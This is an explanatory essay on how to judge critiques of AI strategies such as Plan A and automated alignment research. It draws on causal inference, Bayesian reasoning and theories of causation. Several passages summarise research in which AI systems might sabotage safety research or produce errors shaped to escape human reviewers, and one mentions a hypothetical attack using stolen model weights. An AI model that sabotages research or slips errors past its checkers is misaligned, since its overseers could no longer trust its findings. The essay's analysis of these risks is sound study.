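# Judging whether a critique of an AI strategy was right when the alternative was never tried

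## What does a critique of an AI strategy claim?

An AI strategy is a plan for how a company, a government or a group of governments should handle AI systems much more capable than today's. It usually covers who may build such systems and how fast, what safeguards are needed first, and what the planners will do if something goes wrong. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published part of such a plan in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision, partly on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend.

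Other plans cover the whole world. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a scenario of this kind called *AI 2040*, which it also calls Plan A. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the steps. The United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both sides can audit. They raise the permitted level of capability together, stop in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years using those systems, under heavy guard, to solve alignment. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", so it would not be proved wrong if governments ignored it. A critic can instead dispute how things would go if governments followed it.

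Organisations sometimes appoint people to challenge their plans. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as one formed for "subjecting an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge". The team looks for unexamined assumptions, errors of logic and overlooked options, and works through conditions under which the plan might fail. The name comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and in American Cold War simulations red stood for the Soviet Union. AI developers now mostly use the term more narrowly, for the search for inputs that make a finished model misbehave. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta regret this change because it leaves out the older job of questioning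 a design before anyone builds it. A critique of a strategy is part of that older job, whether an appointed team or an outsider writes it.

### Four claims in one critique

A strategy critique names a specific weakness in a plan and predicts that the weakness will make the plan fail. Usually the critic also recommends an alternative. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reply to the AI Futures Project from the research organisation Forethought, does all three and includes numbers.

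Plan A holds back AI software from about 2030 but lets the stock of computing hardware grow, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. If the deal between the two countries collapsed, anyone who resumed work on software would have all that hardware to run it on. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in hardware makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway period in which AI systems build better AI systems, about five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so an explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and, after two more steps, about 600 times faster in 2040. What would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. Forethought's author would rather freeze hardware and let software advance slowly.

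Taken apart, the critique makes four claims:

1. The flaw exists: under Plan A, hardware piles up while software stands still.
2. Events will expose the flaw: the deal will break down or a party will cheat, and the deterrent in the plan, under which each country can destroy the other's data centres, will not work.
3. The flaw will cause failure: the explosion that follows will be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A.
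4. The alternative would do better: a freeze on hardware would leave the world safer.

These claims are of different kinds. Anyone can check now whether the flaw exists by reading the plan, and the AI Futures Project does not deny that hardware builds up. The claim about exposure is a forecast about governments. The claim about failure is causal, so its strength depends on what would otherwise have happened. The author grants that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, more speed could hardly make matters worse. The author is openly unsure about the alternative, and recommends starting with software partly because switching to hardware later would be easy, whereas few governments would agree to demolish data centres they had already built.

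So a person who says "the critic was right" may mean any of four things. If the deal collapsed in 2033 and no intelligence explosion followed, Forethought's author would have been right about the flaw and the breakdown but wrong about the consequence. If a disastrous explosion did follow, the recommended alternative might still have ended as badly, because software advances leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does, a drawback the author concedes.

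### A company hands over its safety research

The same four claims appear in a smaller case, closer to what AI companies are already doing. A company decides to hand its safety research to AI systems, which propose experiments, run them and write up the results. Staff check the work and use it to decide whether the next model is safe to release. A critic objects that the staff will not keep up, so serious errors will pass and the company will release a dangerous model believing it is safe. The critic advises handing over only as much research as the staff can check thoroughly.

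The company is imaginary, but both positions have real counterparts. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. People still chose the priorities and judged the results, and OpenAI admitted that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capability. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that developers can rely less and less on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out as it works.

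*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest statement of the critic's side. It argues that automated research could yield convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be those that human reviewers overlook. Some errors will look unlike any that a human researcher makes. Because copies of one model share their training, many seemingly separate findings may be wrong for the same reason. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) supports the general point, observing that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors by examining outputs alone.

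How far the flaw extends depends on which research the company hands over. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates experiments, conceptual work on what alignment requires and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a given system better aligned. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiment or formal proof. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide evidence for that hope. They had AI systems devise new training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery of the user, and judged the methods by their scores on public benchmarks, which are standard tests. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each, and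 also worked on a benchmark that the AI systems had not trained against.

That result answers the critic's objection for faults that a benchmark can measure. It does not address the judgements that most concern Bowkis and colleagues, such as how much we can infer from test scores about a stronger model in real use. Somebody also has to choose the benchmarks, as frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. A critic who says only that "checkers will not keep up" could be right about some of the company's research and wrong about the rest.

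In this company's case, the critique claims that staff cannot check the AI systems' work fast enough to catch serious errors. Events expose this flaw when such an error appears in research that a release depends on. The critique claims that the checkers will miss the error and that a dangerous model will be released as a result. It also claims that a smaller handover would have gone better.

A critic can also make a true prediction for a false reason. Bowkis and colleagues list three ways this kind of plan can fail. The AI systems may sabotage the research on purpose. People and AI systems together may find no way to align the next model, in which case everyone knows the plan has failed. Or unintended errors may go unnoticed. Suppose the critic wrote, "This plan will fail, because the checkers will be overwhelmed", and the company abandons the plan after two years without a solution. The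 critic was right that the plan would fail but wrong about why, because the checkers correctly saw that the research had not solved the problem.

The mismatch can be subtler than that. Suppose ten research papers are each sound within their stated uncertainty, and each suggests that the next model is safe. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent results would, and staff who add them up as if they were independent will be much too confident. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as a different mechanism from errors inside individual papers. A critic who expected tired reviewers to miss bad papers would have forecast the disaster correctly but misdescribed its cause, and assigning more reviewers to each paper would have been the wrong fix.

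### The outcome that nobody observes

Two of the four claims are about things that never happened. The claim that missed errors caused the failure is partly about how the release would have gone if the checkers had caught them. The claim that the smaller handover was better is about a course the company did not take. Philosophers and statisticians use the term counterfactual for a statement about what would have happened if something had been done differently. People make such statements constantly, often without noticing. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence recalls the official inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war and finds "a strong argument" that red teaming could have led to a better outcome. That may be true, but Britain took the decision only once, so there is no second outcome to compare with the first.

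Statisticians describe this difficulty by giving each case one outcome for every available choice. They call these its potential outcomes. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment and one year with a new operation. Both numbers are defined before the doctors treat her, but afterward people can learn only the one for the treatment she received.

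Now suppose the AI company goes ahead with its full handover, and a serious error reaches a released model.

| What the company does | Outcome under that choice | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over all its safety research, with staff checking | A serious error reaches a released model | Yes, it happened |
| Hands over only what staff can check thoroughly | Unknown: an error gets through, or none does | No, the company did not do this |

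Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the standard account. Call the case u, the choice under study t and the choice to compare it with c. Let Y(u, t) be the outcome of the case under the first choice, and Y(u, c) its outcome under the other. The causal effect of t, relative to c, is the difference

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe both values for the same case, so nobody can observe the effect. In the company's case, let Y be 1 if a serious error gets through and 0 if none does. The first row of the table is then 1. If the missing value in the second row is 0, the full handover caused the failure. If it is 1, an error would have got through anyway and the full handover had no effect on Y. The observed failure is the same in both cases. The missing value could well be 1, because research by people also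 contains undetected errors, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge.

In Holland's account, an effect is always relative to some other choice, so the company's critic has to defend a separate comparison for each of two claims. The claim that the alternative would do better compares the full handover with the smaller one, which was never tried. The claim that the flaw caused the failure compares it with an equally untried case, the same full handover with checkers who keep up. The answers can differ, because faster checkers might have caught the error, while the smaller handover might have delayed the company so long that a careless rival released something worse. There are further tests for whether a flaw caused a failure.

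Holland thought causal knowledge was possible despite the problem. People get round it daily when they flick a light switch and conclude that the switch controls the light. They can't see the same moment with the switch both on and off, so they assume that the room would respond the same way a minute later and that the first flick did not alter it. Those assumptions are safe for a light, unless it has been flickering by itself. They fail for the company because, if it tried the full handover first, its staff would have learned from that attempt and its models would have changed by the time it tried the smaller one.

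The other way around the problem is to compare many cases and estimate an average effect, as medical trials do. Holland cautions that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to a particular case. Few companies run a frontier AI programme, and nobody assigns their strategies at random, so whatever led a company to choose a handover may also have affected how it turned out.

### Why a model can have a second run

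Red teams that test AI models are in a better position, because an engineer can often run a model again. When an AI agent fails at a long computer task, people commonly explain the failure by reading the record and picking out a likely cause, such as an early mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that reading the record cannot separate what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. They ask researchers to save the state of the system partway through the task, restore it, change only the suspected item in the history that the agent sees, and let the agent continue. Repeated runs with and without the change then provide an estimate of the outcome that would otherwise be unknown.

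Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a comparison from ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents repair a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they worked from a correct copy of the software, and 36.5% when they built on the results of earlier repairs.

Even here, the second run has to start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated working environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of an AI model so that nothing else would vary. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical down to the last character, but they left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers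 saved and restored that position, all 24 matched. The final grades had been the same throughout, so anyone who compared only the end results would have missed the fault.

The imaginary company could use this method to investigate part of its problem. Its engineers could restore an AI researcher to the moment before a mistaken analysis, remove a misleading earlier result from its history, and see whether it repeated the mistake. They would learn something about why that system went wrong. But they could not do the same with the staff member who approved the analysis, the managers who had promised a release date, or the competitors who had just announced their own model.

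## How much can a single outcome tell us about a plan?

The imaginary company has one history, so anyone judging its critic has only one result to go on. That result still provides some information. If the critic and the plan's defender have both said how likely failure is, we can calculate how much using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

Suppose the critic and the defender agree to call the full handover a failure if a serious error reaches a released model within two years. The critic puts the chance of failure at 60% and the defender at 20%. We have no reason to trust either more, so we start by giving each a 50% chance of being right.

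If the plan fails, we divide the 60% probability that the critic gave to failure by the 20% that the other side gave it. The result, called the likelihood ratio, is 3. Multiplying our starting odds of 1 to 1 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1 for the critic, or 75% confidence in the critic. If the plan succeeds, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or one half, so the odds become 1 to 2 and our confidence in the critic falls from 50% to 33%.

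A failure therefore leaves one chance in four that the defender's forecast was right and the company was unlucky. How far a single result can move us depends on how far apart the forecasts were:

| Critic's forecast of failure | Defender's forecast of failure | Confidence in the critic after a failure | Confidence in the critic after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
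| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

A critic who wrote only that the plan "could easily go wrong" gave no number to put in the table. Readers would have to guess one when they already knew the outcome.

### How many plans would settle the argument

With more plans, we could keep multiplying the odds. If we treat odds of 20 to 1, about 95%, as enough to settle the argument, three failures in a row would settle it, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. But even if the critic is right, four plans in ten will succeed, and each success halves the odds.

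To find the average number of plans, it helps to use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. A failure adds ln 3 to the logarithm of the odds and a success adds ln ½, which is negative. If the critic is right, the average gain per plan is

0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln ½ = 0.659 − 0.277 = 0.382.

The target is ln 20 = 2.996, and 2.996 ÷ 0.382 ≈ 7.8, or about eight plans.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that this number is a lower bound for any test that would wrongly favour the critic at most one time in 20. The exact average for these forecasts is higher, at just under nine plans, because the odds move in jumps and overshoot the target. About one time in five, we would need more than eleven plans.

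The figure of eight plans applies to a fairly wide disagreement. If the critic says 60% and the defender 50%, the same calculation gives nearly 150. The calculation also assumes that either the critic or the defender is right. In the wider disagreement, if such plans really fail about 39% of the time, the evidence from failures and successes balances out and does not tend to favour either side, however many plans we watch.

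### Why eight such plans do not exist

The calculation treats each plan as a separate draw with the same chance of failure. Agrawal and colleagues list this restriction among the main limitations of their work. One company making eight two-year attempts in turn would need sixteen years, and its chance of failure would shift as its models and staff changed. We could look at other countries or earlier periods, but *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) points out that it is often unclear which are comparable to the present case.

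Running the eight attempts at the same time in different companies creates another problem, because companies react to one another. If one announces a full handover, a rival may copy it or rush out its own model with fewer checks, and either response can change the first plan's outcome. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that the result in one case depends on choices made in the others. So far we have counted two potential outcomes for the company, one for each of its own choices. If a single rival faces the same two choices, the company has four potential outcomes. With eight companies it has 2⁸ = 256, and we observe only one of them.

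Interference was once a minor worry. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains that plots of farmland do not affect one another if the experimenter leaves enough space between them, but that spillovers are often the norm in social settings. In its example, a rental website adds videos to some of its properties, and customers may switch to those from the plain listings. The comparison would then show a large benefit even though customers rented no more than before.

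The same review calls causal inference under interference "typically impossible to solve without additional structure". That structure is usually an assumption about which of the other choices matter. If we assume that the company's result depends only on its own choice and on how many of its seven rivals hand over their research, the number of potential outcomes falls from 256 to 16. The assumption could easily be wrong, since a careless rival in the lead might affect the result more than six careful ones behind it.

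*How do governments determine policy priorities?* (2019) observes that policy targets often come from international consensus, so different countries' records are unlikely to be independent. If eight governments sign the same summit declaration and copy the same clauses, their results are closer to one trial than to eight.

### The plan on paper and the plan in practice

A company may also carry out a different plan from the one its critic read. For example, the written plan might require two people to check every result, while in the month before a release one person just skims the summary. If an error then gets through, the defender can say that nobody tried the real plan, and the critic can answer that staff with a deadline were always going to cut corners.

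Both replies can be reasonable, because the two sides may have been forecasting different things. Suppose the defender's 20% assumed careful checking, and the defender would have said 50% for hurried checking. If the two kinds of checking were equally likely beforehand, the defender's overall forecast was 35%. Suppose too that the critic's 60% already allowed for cut corners. A failure then raises our confidence in the critic to 63%, instead of the 75% we calculated earlier. A critic can fairly assume sloppy execution, but has to say so before the plan begins.

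### Pressures that shape both the choice and the result

Even if we found many companies, some choosing a full handover and others a smaller one, we could not simply compare their failure rates, because companies do not make these choices at random. A rival's breakthrough might persuade managers to hand over everything and also leave staff less time to check. A newly elected government might permit the plan and also cut the budget of the regulator that would have caught the error. An unexpected jump in AI capabilities might make a full handover more attractive and its errors harder to see. Each of these is a confounder, a factor that affects both the choice and the outcome.

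Comparing the failure rates of companies that chose different plans can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 companies each choose either a full handover or a smaller one. Fifty face fierce competition, and half of those fail whatever they choose. The other 50 face little competition, and a tenth of those fail whatever they choose. Forty of the companies facing fierce competition choose the full handover, but only 10 of the others do. The 50 full handovers then include 20 + 1 = 21 failures, a rate of 42%, while the 50 smaller ones include 5 + 4 = 9, a rate of 18%. These rates make the critic of the full handover appear clearly right, even though the choice had no effect on which companies failed.

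*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) describes the same problem in economic policy. Governments set taxes in response to economic indicators and political pressure, so past data mix the effects of a tax with the effects of whatever prompted it. Balke and Pearl argue that to evaluate a policy, we have to imagine it without the pressures that led governments to adopt it. With 100 companies, we could approximate this by comparing only those under similar pressure, but we can't do that with a single company.

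### How economists build the missing comparison

Economists often have a single case to study, such as one state that passes a law, and they have developed ways to estimate what would have happened there otherwise. The most common is difference-in-differences. Suppose a state requires AI companies to hire outside auditors, and serious incidents there fall from 10 a year to 6. In a neighbouring state without the law, they fall from 12 to 11. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

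(6 − 10) − (11 − 12) = −3.

Assuming the first state would have had the same small decline as its neighbour without the law, the law prevented an estimated three incidents a year.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The first, known as parallel trends, is that incidents in both states would have changed by the same amount without the law, though the states need not start at the same level. The second is that the law had no effect before it came into force. The third is that the law did not affect the neighbour, which rules out the interference described above.

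Nobody can check the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened in the first state without the law. Researchers usually look at whether the two states moved together in earlier years, but Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often miss real differences. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) notes that even a visible difference is ambiguous, because the states may have been on separate paths all along, companies may have started reacting to the law before it took effect, or both.

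When no single neighbour is similar enough, the synthetic control method builds a comparison out of several. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates this with a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected income per person in West Germany. The researchers looked for a weighted average of other rich countries that resembled West Germany before 1990, and arrived at 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. In the 1980s this mixture had an average output per person of $15,802, against $15,809 in the real West Germany. A plain average of the 16 available countries was $13,669. The estimated effect of reunification is the gap between West Germany and the mixture after 1990.

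To judge whether such a gap could be chance, researchers repeat the procedure for each of the other countries, pretending that it had the intervention. If West Germany stands out more than all 16 others, the p-value is 1 in 17, the chance that a country picked at random would rank first. The size of the group limits how convincing the test can be. With one AI company that tried a plan and four that did not, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 5.

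Like difference-in-differences, synthetic controls still go wrong if people react in advance or if the intervention affects the comparison countries. If reunification also hurt Austria, for instance, the mixture would have grown too slowly and the study would have understated the damage to West Germany. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) finds that this error can be much larger than in difference-in-differences when the spillover falls on a heavily weighted country. Dropping that country may leave a poor match, since a country close enough to be affected is often also the one most like the case under study.

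### Plans that leave no one outside

These methods would fail for several reasons if applied to Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China to hold back AI software. Everyone with a stake in the negotiations could watch them unfold, and companies would have good reason to train what they could before the deadline. The United States and China also lead in AI, so no weighted average of other countries could reproduce either one. Abadie warns against using the method when the case under study is too extreme for the others to match. Even in the German study, the mixture could not quite match West Germany's inflation because it had been so low.

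More fundamentally, every country would be affected. If the deal worked, it would lower the risk of catastrophe for Brazil and Norway as well as for the two signatories, and if it collapsed into a sudden race, all four countries would share the consequences. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) explains the resulting error with an example from trade. Manufacturing workers who lose their jobs look for work in services and push wages down there. An economist who uses service workers as the comparison group will underestimate the harm to manufacturing workers, because service workers have lost too. The full effect on manufacturing workers is the measured difference plus the effect on service workers.

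Comparing the countries that signed Plan A's deal with those that didn't could miss nearly all of the deal's effect. Suppose the deal cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in every country, and by a further 2 points in the countries that signed. The comparison would show an effect of 2 points, when the true effect on the signatories was 12.

Economists call this the missing intercept problem. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* describes how a regression that compares regions absorbs economy-wide effects into the terms for whatever all regions share. Recovering those effects takes assumptions from outside the comparison. For household spending, *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf 2023) gives conditions under which an economy responds to extra private spending exactly as it does to extra government spending. Under those conditions, the long record of government budgets can supply the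 missing part. Macroeconomists who study inflation by comparing American states face a similar problem. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes two of them, Nakamura and Steinsson, as saying that translating regional responses into national ones typically requires a complete model of the economy. For a worldwide halt to AI software, we have neither a record of earlier halts nor a model that both sides of the argument would accept.

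### Comparing one rule in one place

A defender of these methods can reply that most plans can be split into parts. Plan A contains rules about audits, chips and the release of models, and a country could adopt just one of them. If that rule is narrow, starts suddenly and affects a small part of the world, the methods' assumptions become much easier to believe.

In 2023, Italy abruptly blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks while the rest of Europe kept it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. The comparison is stronger because the ban was sudden, which gave programmers little time to prepare, and because Italy is small enough that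 its ban probably had little effect on programmers elsewhere.

The same study used a synthetic control to examine web searches and the use of Tor, software that can hide a user's location, and found that Italians turned to tools for getting around the block. The early fall in output therefore measures the effect of a ban that some people evaded, and the recovery may partly reflect how many of them did so. These results are little evidence for or against a prediction that a ban would do lasting harm if people obeyed it.

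Even in such a clean case, the answer depends on what we measure. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, returned to the ban with daily data on over 36,000 users. They found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports research that found the ban widened the gap between well-informed and poorly informed stock market investors. The effect was greatest for companies with few investors abroad, where the chatbot was still available. A prediction that the ban would hurt Italian business would therefore be partly right. It would hold for experienced programmers' routine work but not, at least briefly, for the work of less experienced programmers.

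The imaginary company could run its own comparison by giving twice as many checkers to a randomly chosen half of its research teams, planting known errors in every team's work and counting how many get through. The teams would have to avoid swapping tips about the planted errors, or interference would return on a small scale. The company would then know whether more checkers catch more errors of the kind it planted. It would still not know whether the full handover was safer than the smaller one, because that also depends on what rivals do and on errors nobody thought to plant.

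### A failure rate without a reason

Even if the company's critic somehow got eight comparable handovers and the odds reached 20 to 1, the calculation would use only the number of failures and successes. It could support the claim that such plans fail 60% of the time over the claim that they fail 20% of the time, but it couldn't explain why any particular handover failed. *Challenges in Statistics* similarly distinguishes asking what effect an action has from asking why something happened, and notes that most research on causation has kept to the question about effects.

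Suppose a second critic also forecast a 60% chance of failure. The first expected the checkers to miss honest mistakes, while the second expected the AI systems to sabotage the research. Every failure triples the odds favoring each critic over the defender. But because both critics gave failure the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and ten failures in a row would leave us as unsure as before about which of them had understood the problem.

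## If the predicted failure happens, did the named flaw cause it?

To choose between two critics who predicted the same failure for different reasons, we have to ask what caused that particular failure. Halpern calls this a question of actual causality in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Actual causality concerns specific events, such as whether David got cancer because he smoked for 30 years, rather than general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.

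The usual starting point is the but-for test, which courts also use. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024) gives the example of a driver who speeds through a red light and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have been unharmed if the driver had not been speeding.

The test works well for a simple version of the AI company's story. Suppose the staff miss an error in the AI systems' safety research, so they wrongly believe that a new model will refuse to help with cyberattacks. The company releases the model, and a criminal gang uses it to break into a power grid's controls and black out a region. If the gang had no other way in, the blackout would not have happened without the missed error, so the critic, who said that overwhelmed staff would let such errors through, was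 right about the cause.

Even here the test counts too many things as causes, because the flaw is something people failed to do. If the company's lawyers had studied the research, they could also have caught the error, and the lights would have stayed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses the same problem with a gardener and the Queen, who both fail to water someone's flowers. Some philosophers say a cause has to depart from what is normal or expected. Others say both failures are causes, but only the gardener's is worth mentioning. On either view it is fair to name the checkers, since catching errors was their job.

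### Two disasters that defeat the test

Suppose thieves are also trying to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards.

In one version of the story, the double attack, the company releases the flawed model in the same month that thieves copy its weights. One gang uses the released model and another uses the stolen copy. They break into the same grid on the same night, and each does enough damage to shut it down. If the error had been caught, the gang with the stolen copy would still have caused a blackout, and if the weights had not been stolen, the gang with the released model would have. So neither the missed error nor the theft is a but-for cause of the blackout, even though together they caused it. This is called overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough for the outcome.

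In another version, the early theft, thieves copy the model's weights in March and use them to black out the grid that month. The company had planned to release the model in April with the error still unnoticed, and a gang was waiting to use it against the same grid. The company cancels the release after the blackout. Without the theft, the gang would have blacked out the region in April. The theft is therefore not a but-for cause of the region losing power that spring, although the thieves obviously caused it. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome before a second cause can.

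If a blackout in March and a blackout in April counted as different events, the theft would be a but-for cause of the March one. The philosopher David Lewis, who built the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, rejected this way of rescuing the test. A poison may kill more slowly and painfully on a full stomach, so if any change in the time or manner of a death made it a different death, eating dinner would count as a cause of dying. Distinguishing events by date would also help little with a critic who predicted a disaster within two years and gave no date.

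### Lewis's chains of dependence

Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event depends on another if it would not have happened without it, and that a cause is anything connected to the outcome by a chain of such dependences. The chain can identify the cause even when a backup was ready to produce the same outcome, as long as the backup stopped before the outcome occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins, one of whom holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. Once the bullet is in the air, nobody else is going to shoot, so the victim's death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the shooter having taken aim.

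The same reasoning would work if the company had discovered the theft and cancelled its release before the thieves attacked, because no other attack would have been coming by the time they were inside the grid's controls. But in the early theft, the company cancelled only after the blackout. The April attack was still coming until then, so the blackout did not depend on any step the thieves took. Lewis's original theory therefore wrongly implies that the theft was not a cause.

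Lewis tried two repairs. In 1986 he suggested comparing the case with one in which the thieves do exactly the same things but no flawed release is waiting. In that case the blackout depends on the theft, and because the same process leads from theft to blackout in both cases, the theft should count as a cause in both. In 2000 he proposed asking whether small changes to one event would change when and how the other happens. If the thieves had attacked a day later, the blackout would have come a day later, but a slightly different error in the research would not have changed it.

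This later test gives the right answer about the early theft if we consider only small changes. A larger change, such as the company releasing its flawed model in February, would have made the blackout come sooner. The test also treats too many things as causes. If rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February, the rain would count as a cause of the fire because it affects the timing. Lewis thought cases like the double attack were poor tests of any theory because people have no clear judgement about them.

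### The lawyers' test

Legal scholars can't set overdetermination aside so easily, because under the but-for test, two defendants whose acts would each have caused the harm alone would both escape liability. Richard Wright developed an alternative test called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, report that most scholars consider NESS an improvement on the classic account by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

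In the double attack, the missed error, the release and the first gang's break-in were together enough for a blackout, and the release and break-in would not have been enough without the missed error. The missed error is therefore a cause. The theft is also a cause, because it was a necessary part of a different set of events that was enough for a blackout.

The early theft is harder because the missed error, the planned release and the waiting gang also look like a sufficient set, which would make the missed error a cause of a blackout it had nothing to do with. Wright considered a similar case, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright answered that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Likewise, the missed error could be a cause only if the grid had still been running when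 the released model's attack arrived.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that once the tea was poisoned and Pamela drank it, her death was already guaranteed. Either she was alive when the poison acted, and it killed her, or she was already dead. Halpern also asks where the list of extra conditions would stop, since we might have to add that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

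Wright's defence is that a sufficient set must produce the outcome through causal laws, not merely let us deduce it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) makes this precise by writing the laws as equations and requiring each step from cause to outcome to follow one of them. This rules out the missed error as a cause in the early theft case, because the released model never shut down the grid.

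Beckers also found an odd consequence of the plain NESS test. If the thieves had stayed at home and the gang had caused the blackout in April, the test would count the absence of a theft as a cause, because it left the grid running for the gang to attack. To avoid this, Beckers adds the requirement that a cause make a difference to how the outcome comes about.

### Holding the facts fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl also use equations, but they keep the but-for test and change the situation in which we apply it. Let E be 1 if the staff miss the error, T be 1 if thieves steal the weights and B be 1 if there is a blackout. In the double attack, either is enough, so

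B = max(E, T).

For the early theft we need two more variables. Let S be 1 if the stolen copy shuts down the grid, and R be 1 if the released model does. The thieves strike first, so S = T. The released model can shut down the grid only if the stolen copy has not already, so R is 1 only when E = 1 and S = 0. A blackout happens if either attack succeeds, so B = max(S, R). In the actual story, E, T, S and B are all 1 and R is 0.

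Halpern's 2015 version of the definition has three conditions. First, the suspected cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, it must be possible to prevent the outcome by changing the suspected cause while holding some set of other facts as they actually were. Third, the suspected cause must include nothing superfluous, so if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping it and sneezing" does not count as the cause.

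To test the theft, we hold R at 0, because the released model did not in fact shut down the grid. If we then set T to 0, S becomes 0 and there is no blackout, so the theft is a cause. To test the missed error, we set E to 0. Whichever other facts we hold fixed, the thieves still shut down the grid, so the missed error is not a cause. Holding some facts fixed matches how people argue about such cases, since they point out that the thieves' attack succeeded and the other one never happened. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that it can still seem ad hoc.

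In the double attack, setting E to 0 doesn't prevent the blackout because T is still 1, so we have to change both. Under the 2015 definition, the missed error and the theft are therefore a cause only as a pair, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 versions also allow us to imagine that the theft did not happen. The blackout then depends on the missed error, which makes the missed error a cause by itself.

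| Account | Double attack: was the missed error a cause? | Early theft: was the missed error a cause? | Early theft: was the theft a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No |
| Lewis, 1973 | Left open | No | No |
| NESS, as Wright reads it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Halpern, 2015 | Part of a cause | No | Yes |

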